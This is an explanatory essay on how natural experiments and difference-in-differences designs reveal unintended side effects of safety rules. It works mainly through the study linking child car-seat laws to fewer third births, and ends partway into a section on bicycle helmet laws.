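# Finding the unmeasured side effects of safety rules through natural experiments

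## How a change in the rules can reveal an effect nobody measured

A safety rule is a law, regulation or company policy adopted to reduce a particular harm. People usually judge such a rule by whether that harm fell. But rules also change what things cost and what people choose to do, so they can have side effects, which are good or bad effects on outcomes they were never meant to change. Social scientists look for side effects by comparing the people, places and periods that a rule affected with others that it did not. For example, Nickerson and Solomon (2024) estimated in *Car Seats as Contraception* that American laws requiring child car seats prevented 57 child deaths in crashes in 2017. They also estimated that the laws reduced births by 8,000 that year, because many cars cannot fit three child seats in the back.

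The comparison is possible because rules change on particular dates and in particular places. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different exposure to it. For example, Scotland set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018 and England did not. Researchers then compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries, before and after the change. Some authors use the term only when something close to chance decided who came under the rule. Craig and colleagues prefer the broad meaning because "as-if randomised" is hard to define precisely. The narrow meaning is still a useful reminder that a comparison is fairer when people had less influence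 over whether the rule applied to them.

Natural experiments are well suited to studying side effects because a researcher can choose an outcome years later, even one unrelated to the rule's purpose, as long as someone recorded it. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, note that these studies often rely on existing data, including data that offices collect routinely. States, for example, register every birth for reasons unrelated to car seats. So even when nobody who makes or evaluates a rule tracks an outcome, another office can have decades of good data on it.

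### Why side effects go unmeasured

The simplest reason a side effect goes unmeasured is that an agency is held responsible for only one kind of harm. *The Unintended Consequences of Safety Regulation* (Abdukadirov, 2013) calls this "tunnel vision", a phrase borrowed from the American judge Stephen Breyer, who described it as a "classic administrative disease". The example there is the Transportation Security Administration, which took over the screening of airline passengers in the United States after the attacks of September 2001. Its job was to prevent attacks on aircraft. If some travellers drove to avoid airport queues and died on the road, their deaths did not count against the agency's record.

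A second reason is that the people who bear the loss are often many, each loses a little, and they have no organisation to complain on their behalf. In Abdukadirov's account of the American rules that put corn ethanol into petrol, environmental groups and the farm industry both pressed for the policy, while the poor consumers abroad who then paid more for staple foods had no say in it. Side effects may also leave no identifiable victim. When air bags killed at least 32 American children, investigators could establish the cause of each death, and the regulator amended its rule in 1997. If a couple stop at two children because of a car-seat law, there is no death to investigate, and the couple themselves may not know that the law tipped their decision.

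Agencies could search for such effects but mostly have little reason to. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation for the president, advised American agencies to include offsetting risks in their estimates of costs and benefits. Abdukadirov reports that few do so thoroughly, because the analysis costs money, limited budgets tend to go to new rules before old ones, and careful analysis may force agencies to make an unpopular choice. He says they do count incidental benefits, because these strengthen the case for a rule. His account calls for some caution, since he wrote for the Mercatus Center, a university research centre devoted to market-oriented ideas, and his examples lean towards rules that backfired. His evidence on what agencies leave out is a cursory search for a few terms in the official register of regulations, and he concedes that no study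 has measured how often regulators face such trade-offs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave a more general account of why attention drifts towards whatever is measured. They modelled an employer and a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only signals of the results. Some signals are precise, some are noisy, and some tasks produce none at all. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus on each signal. In the main version of the model, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so the worker puts an extra hour into whichever task brings the highest bonus. Raising the bonus on one task therefore draws effort away from the others. A factory that pays by the piece gets more pieces, but their quality falls or workers neglect the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly complained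 that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for rewarding any other task that competes with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even when one task can be measured well. They also found that an employer who can split the work should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

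Their paper is about employment contracts, so it applies here only by analogy. An official who must report crash deaths every year, but never births, is enough like the pieceworker for the prediction to apply. The analogy fails if nobody had thought of births, since no bonus can direct effort to an outcome nobody has considered. Where the analogy holds, the result on splitting jobs suggests that someone other than the agency in charge of a rule should look for its side effects. Abdukadirov, who argues from politics rather than contract theory, also wants agencies' analysis to be overseen from outside the executive branch.

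### How a rule reaches another outcome

Someone looking for a rule's side effects can start with the four main ways they arise. The rule can raise costs, lead people to do less of something, move them to a substitute, or make them less careful.

Cost is the most general way a rule can cause side effects, and the hardest to measure. People who spend money complying with a rule have less to spend on a better diet or a safer car. Abdukadirov cites estimates by Ralph Keeney that a rule costing more than about $17 million to $21 million per life saved (in 2012 dollars) causes more deaths by making people poorer than it prevents. Later estimates of the threshold ranged from $6.5 million to $20 million. These figures depend on the link between income and mortality, but part of that link exists because illness makes people poor, so it is hard to say how many deaths the cost of a rule would cause.

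Researchers can more easily observe people doing less of something. In 2001 the Food and Drug Administration advised pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children to eat less of certain fish that are high in mercury. It expected them to switch to other fish, but many ate less fish of every kind and so got less of the omega-3 fatty acids that matter for a child's development. Airport screening is the standard example of people substituting one activity for another. Abdukadirov cites research in which screening led 6 percent of passengers to drive instead of fly, mostly on short routes, and driving carries 8.9 times the risk of death per mile of flying. The researchers linked more than 100 road deaths in the last quarter of 2002 to the extra trouble of flying.

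The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drive more dangerously in safer cars, and others have looked for the same response elsewhere. Abdukadirov reports one estimate that when compulsory car insurance reduced the share of uninsured motorists, traffic deaths rose by 2 percent for each percentage point of the reduction. Insured drivers no longer pay the full cost of a crash, and apparently some of them take less care to avoid one.

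Air bags do not fit any of the four, because the device itself did the harm. Early crash tests used a dummy the size of an adult man, so the designers had not tested the effect on children. Later studies estimated that air bags cut deaths by 24 percent among adults but raised them by 34 percent among children under ten. Air bags had saved at least 1,664 lives by 1996, so anyone who looked only at the total would have seen a success and missed the harm to children. A rule's side effect can be a change in the same outcome the rule was meant to improve, but in a different group of people.

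Side effects can also be good, and they arise in the same ways as harmful ones. A rule that makes driving more expensive will probably reduce exhaust fumes as well as crashes. Sometimes only the people affected can identify the benefit. Craig and colleagues describe interviews about the 2012 Olympics in which Londoners said they felt safer with the heavy security in their neighbourhoods. The researchers had not expected this, and no routine dataset would have recorded it.

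### From before-and-after to a fair comparison

In a hypothetical state, a new safety law makes having another child more expensive for some families (the "affected families"). These families average 10.0 births per 100 families in the year before the law and 9.0 in the year after. This drop alone doesn't show that the law reduced births by one per 100 families.

That conclusion assumes that births would otherwise have stayed at 10.0, and there is no reason to believe it. A before-and-after comparison mixes the rule's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Rents may have risen, jobs may have become scarcer, or couples may have been having fewer children every year for a decade. The airport case has the same problem. Road deaths rose sharply in the months after September 2001, but many people were then afraid of flying, regardless of the queues.

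The researcher needs the counterfactual, the number of births the same families would have had in the same year without the law, which nobody can observe. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) defines two potential outcomes for each family or state, Y(1) with the rule and Y(0) without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Every design below estimates the missing one from what happened to others.

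Difference-in-differences does it with a comparison group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular research design of its kind. Suppose that births among similar families in other states, which passed no law, went from 10.0 to 9.7. That fall of 0.3 is the estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the counterfactual for the state with the law is 10.0 − 0.3 = 9.7. The actual figure was 9.0:

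(9.0 − 10.0) − (9.7 − 10.0) = −1.0 + 0.3 = −0.7

The estimated effect is 0.7 fewer births per 100 affected families. It depends on an assumption called parallel trends: without the law, births in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. In the notation of Roth and colleagues, with D = 1 for the group under the rule, D = 0 for the comparison group, and E for the average,

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0]

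The subscripts stand for the periods before and after. The left side includes Y₂(0) for the group under the rule, which nobody can observe, so data cannot prove the assumption. The assumption does allow the two groups to differ in level. If families elsewhere had started at 12.0 births and fallen to 11.7, the answer would still be −0.7. A state may even have passed its law because its birth rate was high, as long as the rate was not already heading in a different direction.

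Two other assumptions are easier to overlook. One is that the law has no effect before it starts, which is false if couples hurry to have a baby before then. The other is that the law has no effect on the comparison group, which is false if families move across the state line to escape it.

### Adding a third difference

Suppose that a large employer in the state closed in the same year. The closure also reduced births, so parallel trends does not hold, and some of the −0.7 is due to the closure. To separate the two effects, we can look at other kinds of families who lived through the closure but whom the law did not affect. Among these families, births went from 8.0 to 7.7 in the state with the law and from 8.0 to 7.8 elsewhere.

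| Kind of family | Place | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind the law affects | State with the law | 10.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| The kind the law affects | Elsewhere | 10.0 | 9.7 | −0.3 |
| Unaffected | State with the law | 8.0 | 7.7 | −0.3 |
| Unaffected | Elsewhere | 8.0 | 7.8 | −0.2 |

The difference-in-differences for unaffected families is −0.3 − (−0.2) = −0.1. The law should have done nothing to them, so this −0.1 is an estimate of how much worse the year was in that state for other reasons. Subtracting it from the first result gives the triple difference:

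−0.7 − (−0.1) = −0.6

Strezhnev (2023), in *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption*, describes the triple-differences design as a "primary" difference-in-differences minus a "placebo" one. In an early example from 1994, Jonathan Gruber studied American states that made health insurers cover maternity care. He compared the labour-market outcomes of people who might have a child in states with and without the mandate, then subtracted the same comparison for people in those states who could not become pregnant. Agan and Starr (2018) studied how laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records affect racial discrimination. They used a less obvious unaffected group, employers who had never asked about criminal records.

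A triple difference design fits when a rule applies only to people who meet two conditions. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators*, state these as living in a place that has the rule and belonging to the part of the population it covers. Olden and Møen (2022), in *The triple difference estimator*, showed that the design does not require parallel trends for each kind of family separately. Both difference-in-differences estimates can be wrong, provided they are wrong by the same amount, because the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

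In the example, affected families had 2.0 more births per 100 than unaffected ones before the law, both in the state that passed it and elsewhere. The gap then narrowed to 1.3 in that state and to 1.9 elsewhere. The difference of −0.6 is the law's effect only if the gap in that state would also have narrowed to 1.9 without the law. An employer's closure that lowers births equally among both kinds of family doesn't change the gap, so it doesn't bias the estimate. But a cut in state benefits for larger families in the same year could fall only on the affected families, and the triple difference would then include the effect of that cut as well as the law's.

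The unaffected families must also be truly unaffected. Some of them might have one child, expect the law to make a large family impractical later, and put off having a second. The law would then have caused part of the −0.1, so subtracting all of it would remove some of the law's real effect, and the true figure would be closer to −0.7. Researchers can't tell this case from the closed factory by arithmetic alone. They have to know enough about the families to judge which is more likely.

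The conditions about timing and movement still apply. If the couples who most want another child leave for a neighbouring state, births fall in one place and rise in the other even though nobody has had fewer children. With only 1,000 families in each row of the table, chance alone would also typically shift each birth rate by about one per 100, which is more than the estimated effect. The estimate of −0.6 could be quite precise if it came from complete birth records for millions of families.

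If all this holds, the law reduced births among affected families in the state by about 6 percent, from the 9.6 per 100 they would have had without it to 9.0. This is an average, and families elsewhere might respond differently.

### Regression, synthetic controls and placebo tests

Researchers seldom do these subtractions by hand. They run a regression with fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each place, year or group. In the version that Roth and colleagues give for two groups and two periods, the equation is

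Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + β(Dᵢ × Afterₜ) + εᵢₜ

The term αᵢ is a baseline for each state or family i that removes whatever stays constant about it, such as religion or a long habit of large families. The term φₜ is a baseline for each period that removes whatever happens to everybody at once, such as a national recession, and εᵢₜ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient β is then the extra change in the group under the rule, which in this simple case is exactly the −0.7 from the subtraction.

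A triple difference needs more baselines, one for each kind of family in each state, one for each state in each year, and one for each kind of family in each year. The state-by-year baseline absorbs the effect of the closed factory. Regression matches simple subtraction less closely when states adopt a law at different times, or when the groups are comparable only after adjusting for things like age.

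Some rules affect a single city or country that no other place closely resembles. Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed the synthetic control for such cases in papers published in 2003 and 2010. Abadie (2021), in *Synthetic Controls*, says the method is meant to estimate the effects of events on a small number of large units. The researcher combines several places that the rule didn't affect, weighting each so that the mixture tracks the affected place before the change. If births stand at 11.0 in one neighbour and 9.0 in another, an equal mixture matches a state at 10.0. The mixture should match over many years, because two places can agree in one year by accident. The estimated effect is the difference between the affected place and the mixture after the change. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that perfunctory applications that ignore the context and the data can give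 misleading estimates. Craig and colleagues add that the quality of the mixture is not always easy to establish.

A placebo test repeats the analysis where the rule should have had no effect. The researcher can pretend that the law began two years earlier or that a neighbouring state passed it, or replace births with an outcome the law could not plausibly affect. The result should be near zero. If the imaginary law also appears to reduce births by 0.7, the method is picking up something other than the law, and the real result is much weaker evidence of the law's effect.

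The unaffected families in the example are a placebo test of this kind, and they failed it slightly, because their result was −0.1 when it should have been zero. A triple difference subtracts that number as a correction, but a sceptic may see it as a warning, and how serious a warning depends on its size. If the unaffected families had come out at −0.5, subtraction would still have given an answer of −0.2, but that would be a small remainder after a large correction. Even a modest mistake about whether the two kinds of family shared the same bad year could account for all of it.

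## Child car-seat laws and third births

Car seats are a good first case because the suspected mechanism is specific. If needing a larger car discourages people from having a third child, births should fall among women who already have two children young enough to need seats, and hardly at all among anyone else. Nickerson and Solomon could therefore run placebo tests on several groups. Some of the results are close to what the theory predicts, but two are far from it.

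The study began as a working paper dated July 2020, and the *Journal of Law and Economics* published it in 2024. In the published abstract, Nickerson and Solomon kept the working paper's estimates for 2017, its 0.73-percentage-point drop in the yearly chance of giving birth, and its total of 145,000 births lost since 1980. The working paper has the detailed estimates. *On Car Seats as Contraception*, a blog essay about the study, quotes a later draft with the same main detailed estimates.

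### How the age limits rose

Fillmore, Hall and Ho (2021), in *Do Car Seat Laws Cause People to Buy Larger Cars?*, report that Tennessee had the first car-seat law in 1978 and that nearly every state had one by 1985. They found that the average age limit rose from under three in 1985 to nearly seven by 2020. Nickerson and Solomon found that every change to a state's limit had raised it, and that the median limit had reached eight.

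Car-seat laws with low age limits can barely affect family size. If the limit is four, a woman needs three seats at once only if her third child arrives before her first turns four, so the gaps between births must average less than two years. If the limit is eight, the gaps need only average less than four years, as they do in many families. According to the draft quoted in the blog essay, until 1983 almost no women had two children who both needed seats, but the share was about 1.5 percent in 2000 and over 6 percent by 2010. Most of the laws' possible effect on births is therefore recent, even though the laws are more than forty years old.

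### Rebuilding family histories from the census

Nickerson and Solomon worked out women's birth histories from data that recorded each household at a single point in time, though following a large number of women through all their fertile years would have been ideal. They used the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey for 2000 to 2017 and samples of the 1990 and 2000 censuses. Both list the ages of the children in a household, which show when their mother gave birth. A woman aged 30 in 2010 who lives with a six-year-old and a three-year-old had babies in about 2004 and 2007, and in no other year since she turned 18. One survey form therefore yields a record for each year of her adult life. Doing this for millions of women produced 69.7 million yearly records.

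The method fails if children have already left home, so the main sample includes only women aged 35 or under when surveyed. Any child born after such a woman turned 18 would still be a minor. The sample still misses children who live elsewhere, for example with their father after a divorce. This may partly explain why women in the sample had an 8.4 percent chance of giving birth in a given year, while official figures suggest about 9.1 percent. Nickerson and Solomon also had to assume that each woman had always lived in the state where she was surveyed. Most moves would make the comparison between states less precise and the effect look smaller. A bigger limitation is that the survey recorded whether a household had a car, and whether a man lived there, only on the survey date. Either could have been different when the woman was deciding whether to have another child.

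In "Car Seats as Contraception," Jordan Nickerson and David Solomon read each amendment to the state car-seat laws and recorded the age at which a child could switch to an ordinary seat belt. Where a state used height or weight, they took the age at which half of all children would qualify.

### What the regression compares

In simplified form, the regression is

Birthᵢₜ = β × BothBoundᵢₜ + [county × year × number of children] + [children's ages] + [woman's characteristics] + εᵢₜ

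Birthᵢₜ is 1 if woman i gave birth in year t, and 0 otherwise. Nickerson and Solomon call a child "bound" if the law requires a car seat at the child's age. BothBoundᵢₜ is 1 if the woman has exactly two children and both are bound. The coefficient β is the change in her chance of giving birth that year when the law covers both children.

The brackets are fixed effects and other controls. The first bracket gives a separate baseline to every combination of county, year and number of children. It removes the effects of anything that influenced all the two-child women in a county that year, such as a factory closure or a fashion for small families. The second gives a baseline to every combination of children's ages, because the chance of giving birth next year differs between a woman with a toddler and a baby and a woman whose children are ten and eight. The woman's characteristics are her age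 and race and, in fuller versions, her household's income and education and whether a man lives with her. The fullest version lets the effect of each characteristic vary by place and by year.

An invented example illustrates what β measures. Suppose one state requires car seats until age six and another until age eight. A woman whose children are seven and five needs two car seats only in the stricter state, while a woman whose children are three and one needs two in either state. In the lenient state, women with the younger pair have a 12.0 percent chance of another birth and women with the older pair have a 6.0 percent chance, a gap of 6.0 points. In the stricter state, the chances are 11.0 and 4.3 percent, a gap of 6.7 points. The 0.7-point difference between the gaps is the estimated reduction in the chance of another birth from requiring a car seat for the seven-year-old.

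The design is much like a triple difference because it also includes changes over time. States raised their limits in different years, which can bias such a regression if the effect varies between states or grows over time.

### The main estimate

| Version of the regression | Change in the yearly chance of a birth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Baselines for county, year, number and ages of children only | −0.42 |
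| Adding the woman's age and race | −0.55 |
| Adding income, education and presence of a man | −0.62 |
| Letting all of these vary by place and year (main estimate) | −0.73 |
| Main version, women up to age 40 when surveyed | −0.69 |
| Main version, data from 2000 on | −0.48 |

Women aged 18 to 35 with two children had a 9.36 percent chance of giving birth in a given year, so a drop of 0.73 percentage points is a relative drop of about 8 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent range from about −0.98 to −0.48 percentage points.

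A sceptical commentary, *Do Car Seat Mandates Reduce the Number of Children Families Have?* (2020), objected that the study is correlational and needs many controls to isolate the effect. This is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, which grows by almost three quarters when controls for women's characteristics are added. The direction is less doubtful, because every version of the estimate is negative and has a t-statistic above 2.5 in absolute value.

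The estimate from 2000 on uses only about two fifths of the records, but there are two reasons to prefer it. Before then, the laws rarely applied to two children at once. The earlier records also leave out more of the older women the further back they go. For example, a woman who was 33 in 1997 was 36 when the first yearly survey took place in 2000, so she is not in the sample. The blog essay also treats this estimate, −0.48, as the safer guide to the effect of today's laws.

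### Families the law should hardly affect

Nickerson and Solomon ran the same analysis on families for whom fitting a third child seat in the car should not be a problem. If a woman has two children and the law requires a car seat for only one of them, she would need two seats after another birth. A woman with one child would also need two. Families with three or more children have presumably solved the problem already, or need a larger car regardless of the law. The law is irrelevant to families without a car. In households without a man, the front passenger seat is more likely to be free for the oldest child.

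| Group | Estimated effect (points) | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Two children, one bound | +0.18 | −0.10 to +0.47 |
| One child, bound | −0.28 | −0.73 to +0.17 |
| Three or more children, two bound | +0.25 | +0.07 to +0.43 |
| Two children, both bound, no car | −1.005 + 1.820 = +0.8 | not reported |
| Two children, both bound, no man | −0.950 + 2.066 = +1.1 | not reported |

The theory predicts an effect close to zero in every row. Families with two children, one of them bound by the law, fit this well. One-child families fit it less clearly than "no significant effect" suggests, because the range extends to −0.73, as large as the main estimate. When Nickerson and Solomon included women up to 40, the one-child estimate shrank to −0.14, which fits the theory better but is still imprecise. The estimate for the larger families is slightly positive, and it also shrinks, to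 +0.08, when the older women are included.

The last two rows require addition. In the regression that separates households by car ownership, −1.005 is the effect for women with a car, and 1.820 is how much higher the effect is for women without one. The effect for women without a car is the sum, about +0.8 points. Taken literally, this means car-seat laws made women without cars more likely to have a third child. For women living without a man, the sum is +1.1. Congress's Joint Economic Committee overlooked this when it wrote in *Cars, Kids, and Unintended Costs* (2020) that the laws seem to have no effect on families without access to a car.

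Chance is an unlikely explanation. Nickerson and Solomon give no standard errors for the sums, but the standard error of a sum can't be larger than the standard errors of its two parts added together. It is therefore at most 0.39 for women without a car and 0.32 for women without a man. The effects are 2.1 and 3.5 times as large as these upper limits.

Nickerson and Solomon take both results as support for their mechanism because, they argue, living without a car or a man more than cancels the effect. They are right about the direction, since the laws should matter less in these households. But a placebo test should give a result near zero, and both results are larger than the study's main estimate of 0.73. Mistakes about who had a car at the time would not explain this. If some of the "carless" women had cars when they were deciding whether to have a third child, their figure should lie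 between zero and the car owners' −1.0, but it is well above zero.

A more plausible explanation is the timing of births. When the law requires car seats for both of a woman's children, both children are young. The regression includes a separate baseline for carless women with two children, but its baselines for children's ages are the same for all women. If women without a car, or without a man in the household, tend to space their births more closely, they will have more births while their children are young than the shared baselines predict. Car owners will have fewer than predicted, and both differences will appear in the regression as effects of the law.

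This would produce a contrast between the groups even if the laws had no effect. It would not necessarily bias the overall figure of −0.73, because the shared baselines are about right for women as a whole. But the contrast by car ownership, which looks like the most persuasive evidence for the mechanism, would lose most of its value.

The results by income support the same conclusion. Among car owners, the effect falls by 0.29 points with each higher tenth of the income distribution. If the tenths are numbered from one to ten, that implies about +0.5 points for the poorest tenth and −2.1 for the richest. The price of a minivan would probably deter the poor most. Nickerson and Solomon found the pattern surprising, and suggested that richer parents obey the law more carefully or dislike being seen in a minivan. Those reasons could explain a weaker effect among the poor, but not a positive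 one. The shared baselines would also explain this result if richer women wait longer between births. Estimating separate children's-age baselines by income, car ownership and presence of a man would show whether the shared baselines are responsible.

### Could protective parents explain both?

In the comments on *On Car Seats as Contraception*, one reader passed on another objection, that Americans may have come to believe children need much more protection than they used to. This belief could lead legislators to raise the age limits and parents to have fewer children, without either causing the other.

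The fixed effects deal with the simple form of this objection. If protective parents want smaller families, births will fall among all two-child women in a county, whatever their children's ages, and the baseline for that county, year and number of children will account for the fall.

They do not address a change in birth spacing. Protective parents might wait longer before the next baby to give each child more attention. In a state where this attitude spread as the limit rose, women with two small children would have fewer births, and women with older children would have relatively more. This closely resembles the pattern Nickerson and Solomon attribute to the law. The children's-age baselines are the same in every state and year, so they can't account for such a change. Protective parents would probably delay the second child too, and the estimate for one-child families is too imprecise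 to rule that out. If the attitude is most common among well-off couples, it would also help explain why the effect grows with income.

The exact ages covered by the laws could separate the two explanations. If the laws cause the drop in births, raising a state's limit from six to eight should quite suddenly reduce births among women whose older child is six or seven, but not among those whose older child is eight or nine. A gradual change in how people raise children would be unlikely to stop at a child's eighth birthday or to start in the year the law changed. The main estimate averages over all such changes in the law, so it can't show whether births fell in this pattern. No other team appears to have published a re-analysis of the births data that checks this.

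### Do the laws make people buy larger cars?

Car seats can deter parents from having another child only if parents find the seats a problem, and there are reasons to doubt this mechanism. The reader who passed on the objection about protective parents had also fitted three children across the back of an especially small car for over a year, after some trouble choosing the right seats. Another commenter, who had considered a third child, said that daycare costs mattered far more and had not known about the state's law. In their later draft, Nickerson and Solomon concede that people rarely say outright that car seats stopped them from having a third child, though many complain about the seats. They also find it puzzling that the effect is so large when a bigger car costs little compared with raising a child. They suggest that people may give too much weight to an expense they face before the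 baby is born.

Survey figures in the same draft are more favourable. Around the birth of a child, 51 percent of parents changed their car, and 38 percent of those, or about one in five of all parents, called car seats a large or very large factor.

Fillmore and colleagues looked for the response in data on car ownership. Their May 2021 draft is unfinished, and its abstract has "XXX" in place of the cost per child. They used a triple difference, comparing households with and without children, in states with and without stricter laws, before and after the change. In a national travel survey, an age limit of four or more raised the share of families with two or three children that owned a van or sport utility vehicle (SUV) by 8.1 percentage points, relative to childless households. Every 100 of these families had about 12 more vans and SUVs and 6 fewer ordinary cars, and the total number of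 vehicles hardly changed.

So families seem to have switched to larger cars, as the mechanism requires. But the same laws raised ownership of them by 5.2 points among families with one child, who have no third seat to fit. When Fillmore and colleagues compared families with two and three children, they found no significant difference. They point out that a tall, roomy vehicle makes it easier to install a seat and strap a child into it. That would explain the result for one-child families, but it weakens the case for a special obstacle at the third child, because a couple who bought an SUV for their first baby may already have room for three seats.

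Alternatively, parents in the states that raised their limits may have been switching to SUVs faster than childless people for reasons unrelated to the laws. In an event study with a different survey, Fillmore and colleagues found no sign of such a trend in the five years before a change. But when they compared whole states, they found no evidence that stricter laws increased the number of large vehicles on the road. The draft also gives two very different estimates of how many large vehicles the higher limits added by 2017, about 1 million in the text and 3.6 million in a table. Overall, the draft provides some evidence that car seats influence which cars parents buy, but little evidence about third births.

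### Births delayed and births that never happened

If a woman postpones her third child until her oldest outgrows the car seat, the estimate of −0.73 counts the delayed birth as a lost one, although she ends up with the same number of children. Nickerson and Solomon used two methods to remove such cases.

The simpler method measures how many years a woman's first two children will both be required to use car seats, starting from the second child's birth, and whether she had a third child by the time of the survey. For example, if she has a two-year-old and a newborn in a state where the requirement ends at age eight, both will need car seats for six years. Each extra year reduced the chance of a third child by 0.60 percentage points, so six years reduced it by 3.6 points compared with none. The women were surveyed at 35 or younger, so some of the missing third births may have been delayed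 rather than prevented.

The other method is a simulation. Nickerson and Solomon re-estimated the regression with extra terms for the year in which the older child outgrows the law and the four years after it, to capture births that parents had put off. They then simulated women's lives year by year from age 18 to 35 under different laws, 500 times. Each simulated birth changed a woman's chances of later births, because she now had one more child. They compared the lasting loss of births with the loss that the original estimate implies, and concluded that about 70 percent of the effect is permanent.

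The headline numbers come from these simulations, which compare the actual laws with different alternatives. A limit of three in every state would have led to 8,000 more births in 2017 than the actual laws did. The estimate of 145,000 fewer births since 1980 uses a limit of two as the comparison, and over 90 percent of that loss falls after 2000. If the true yearly effect is −0.48 rather than −0.73, and the rest of the calculation scales with it, the loss for 2017 is closer to 5,000.

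These numbers are large compared with the deaths prevented but small compared with the decline in American fertility. The simulations imply that lowering the age limit from eight to four would give the average woman 0.0076 more children. Total fertility fell from 2.12 children per woman in 2007 to 1.73 in 2018, so even a change that large would offset only about 2 percent of the fall.

### The 57 deaths

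Nickerson and Solomon estimated the number of lives saved using the federal register of fatal crashes from 1975 to 2018. They calculated the death rate for children of each age in each state and year, and compared ages the law covered with ages it did not. Their fullest model has separate baselines for each state in each year, each age in each year, and each age in each state. Among children up to eight, the estimated reduction was 0.14 deaths per 100,000 children a year, with a standard error of about 0.21. They then estimated the effect separately for each year of age, multiplied each estimate by the number of children covered in 2017, and added the results to get 57 deaths prevented that year. Including children up to 14 lowered the total to 40. Using the most favourable estimates, and treating every apparent increase in deaths as zero, raised it to 140.

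In most versions of the analysis, the results were consistent with the laws saving nobody, but also with a fairly large benefit. If the laws covered roughly 30 million children in 2017, the 95 percent range around the average effect runs from about 165 deaths prevented to 80 deaths added. The figure of 57 deaths prevented is a best guess within that range, so the ratio of 141 lost births to each death prevented is also a best guess.

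A cruder comparison also suggests that the laws had a small benefit. Between 1978 and 2017, crash deaths fell by 73 percent among children up to eight and by 72 percent among children aged nine to twelve, whom the laws hardly affected.

Research on the seats helps explain why the laws achieved so little. In *Evidence that Seat Belts are as Effective as Child Safety Seats*, Levitt (2005) studied 37,635 children aged two to six in crashes that killed at least one person. Of the children with no restraint, 29.3 percent died, compared with 18.3 percent of those in safety seats, 19.2 percent of those in lap and shoulder belts, and 16.7 percent of those in lap belts only. The seats still had no advantage over belts after he controlled for the vehicle, the driver and the type of crash.

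The register omits crashes that everyone survived, so it could miss some of the lives that seats save. Levitt therefore repeated the analysis on two-car crashes in which someone in the other car died, because the register includes these whether or not the child survives, and he got the same result. He left out children under two, who rarely wear seat belts, so his findings are not evidence against seats for babies.

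Jones and Ziebarth (2014), in *Successful Scientific Replication and Extension of Levitt (2008)*, rebuilt the dataset from Levitt's published description and got almost the same estimates. Belts still did as well as seats in crashes from 2004 to 2011. They warn that, in the full sample for the original years, they could have detected only a difference of 2.7 percentage points or more in the death rate, so they could have missed a benefit even if seats saved one in eight of the children who die wearing belts. They also cite later work by Levitt and Joseph Doyle in which seats reduced minor injuries by 25 percent, a benefit that a count of deaths leaves out.

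If car seats and seat belts are about equally good at preventing deaths, a law saves lives only by getting unrestrained children into one or the other. Jones and Ziebarth also studied whether the laws did this. According to a summary by Ohio State University, where Jones worked, most parents who responded to the laws already buckled their children up. They switched from belts to seats, and the number of unrestrained children stayed the same.

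In October 2020 the Joint Economic Committee cited the 8,000 births and 57 deaths as a reason to consider removing rules that make it harder for people to become parents. Weighing the births against the deaths requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the data. When a child dies in a crash, a life ends and a family loses a child they know. Nobody dies when a couple stop at two children, though they may miss a child they wanted. Some people think the absence of a happy life is a loss in itself, and they might oppose the laws even if they prevented ten times as many deaths. Others think it matters only to the parents, and they could accept every figure in the study and still support the laws.

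*On Car Seats as Contraception* proposes ending the requirement at age four as a compromise. Nickerson and Solomon's simulations suggest that this would have restored 7,700 of the 8,000 births lost in 2017. The essay also argues that the change would keep most of the safety benefit, but Nickerson and Solomon's estimates by age suggest that it would lose most of it. The largest reductions in deaths are for four- and five-year-olds, at 0.60 and 0.87 per 100,000. With about 4 million American children of each age, those two groups account for nearly all of the 57 deaths prevented.

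## Helmet laws, cycling, motorcycle theft and organ donation

Helmet laws can affect other outcomes more directly than car-seat laws, which affect births only through the size of the family car. Many children hate wearing bicycle helmets, and they can obey a helmet law by giving up cycling. Motorcycle helmet laws have had less obvious side effects. When West Germany began fining riders without helmets, motorcycle thefts fell by more than half. When American states repealed their helmet laws, more organs became available for transplant.

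### Children who stopped cycling

Over about 15 years, 21 American states passed laws requiring children to wear bicycle helmets. Most of the laws covered children under 16, and the usual penalty was a warning or a small fine. Carpenter and Stehr (2010), in *Intended and Unintended Effects of Youth Bicycle Helmet Laws*, compared changes in states that passed a law with changes elsewhere over the same years. They used the federal register of fatal crashes, a telephone survey of parents and a survey of high-school students.

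Among children under 16, cycling deaths fell by about 19 percent (95 percent range about 5 to 32 percent). Among people aged 16 to 30, whom most of the laws did not cover, the estimated fall was 6 percent and could easily be due to chance. By parents' reports, the share of children who always or almost always wore a helmet rose by 10.7 percentage points, or 35 percent. Helmet use among the high-school students changed much less, by 0.6 points from a very low base.

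Both surveys also showed less cycling. The share of children who had ridden a bicycle in the past year fell by 3.0 percentage points according to parents and 3.8 points according to students aged 15 and under, a relative fall of 4 to 5 percent.

Carpenter and Stehr then used a triple difference to compare students below their state's age limit with students at or above it. They estimated a fall of 3.1 points, or 4.7 points when they limited the sample to 15- and 16-year-olds. These estimates could be too small if some 16-year-olds gave up cycling because their younger friends had.

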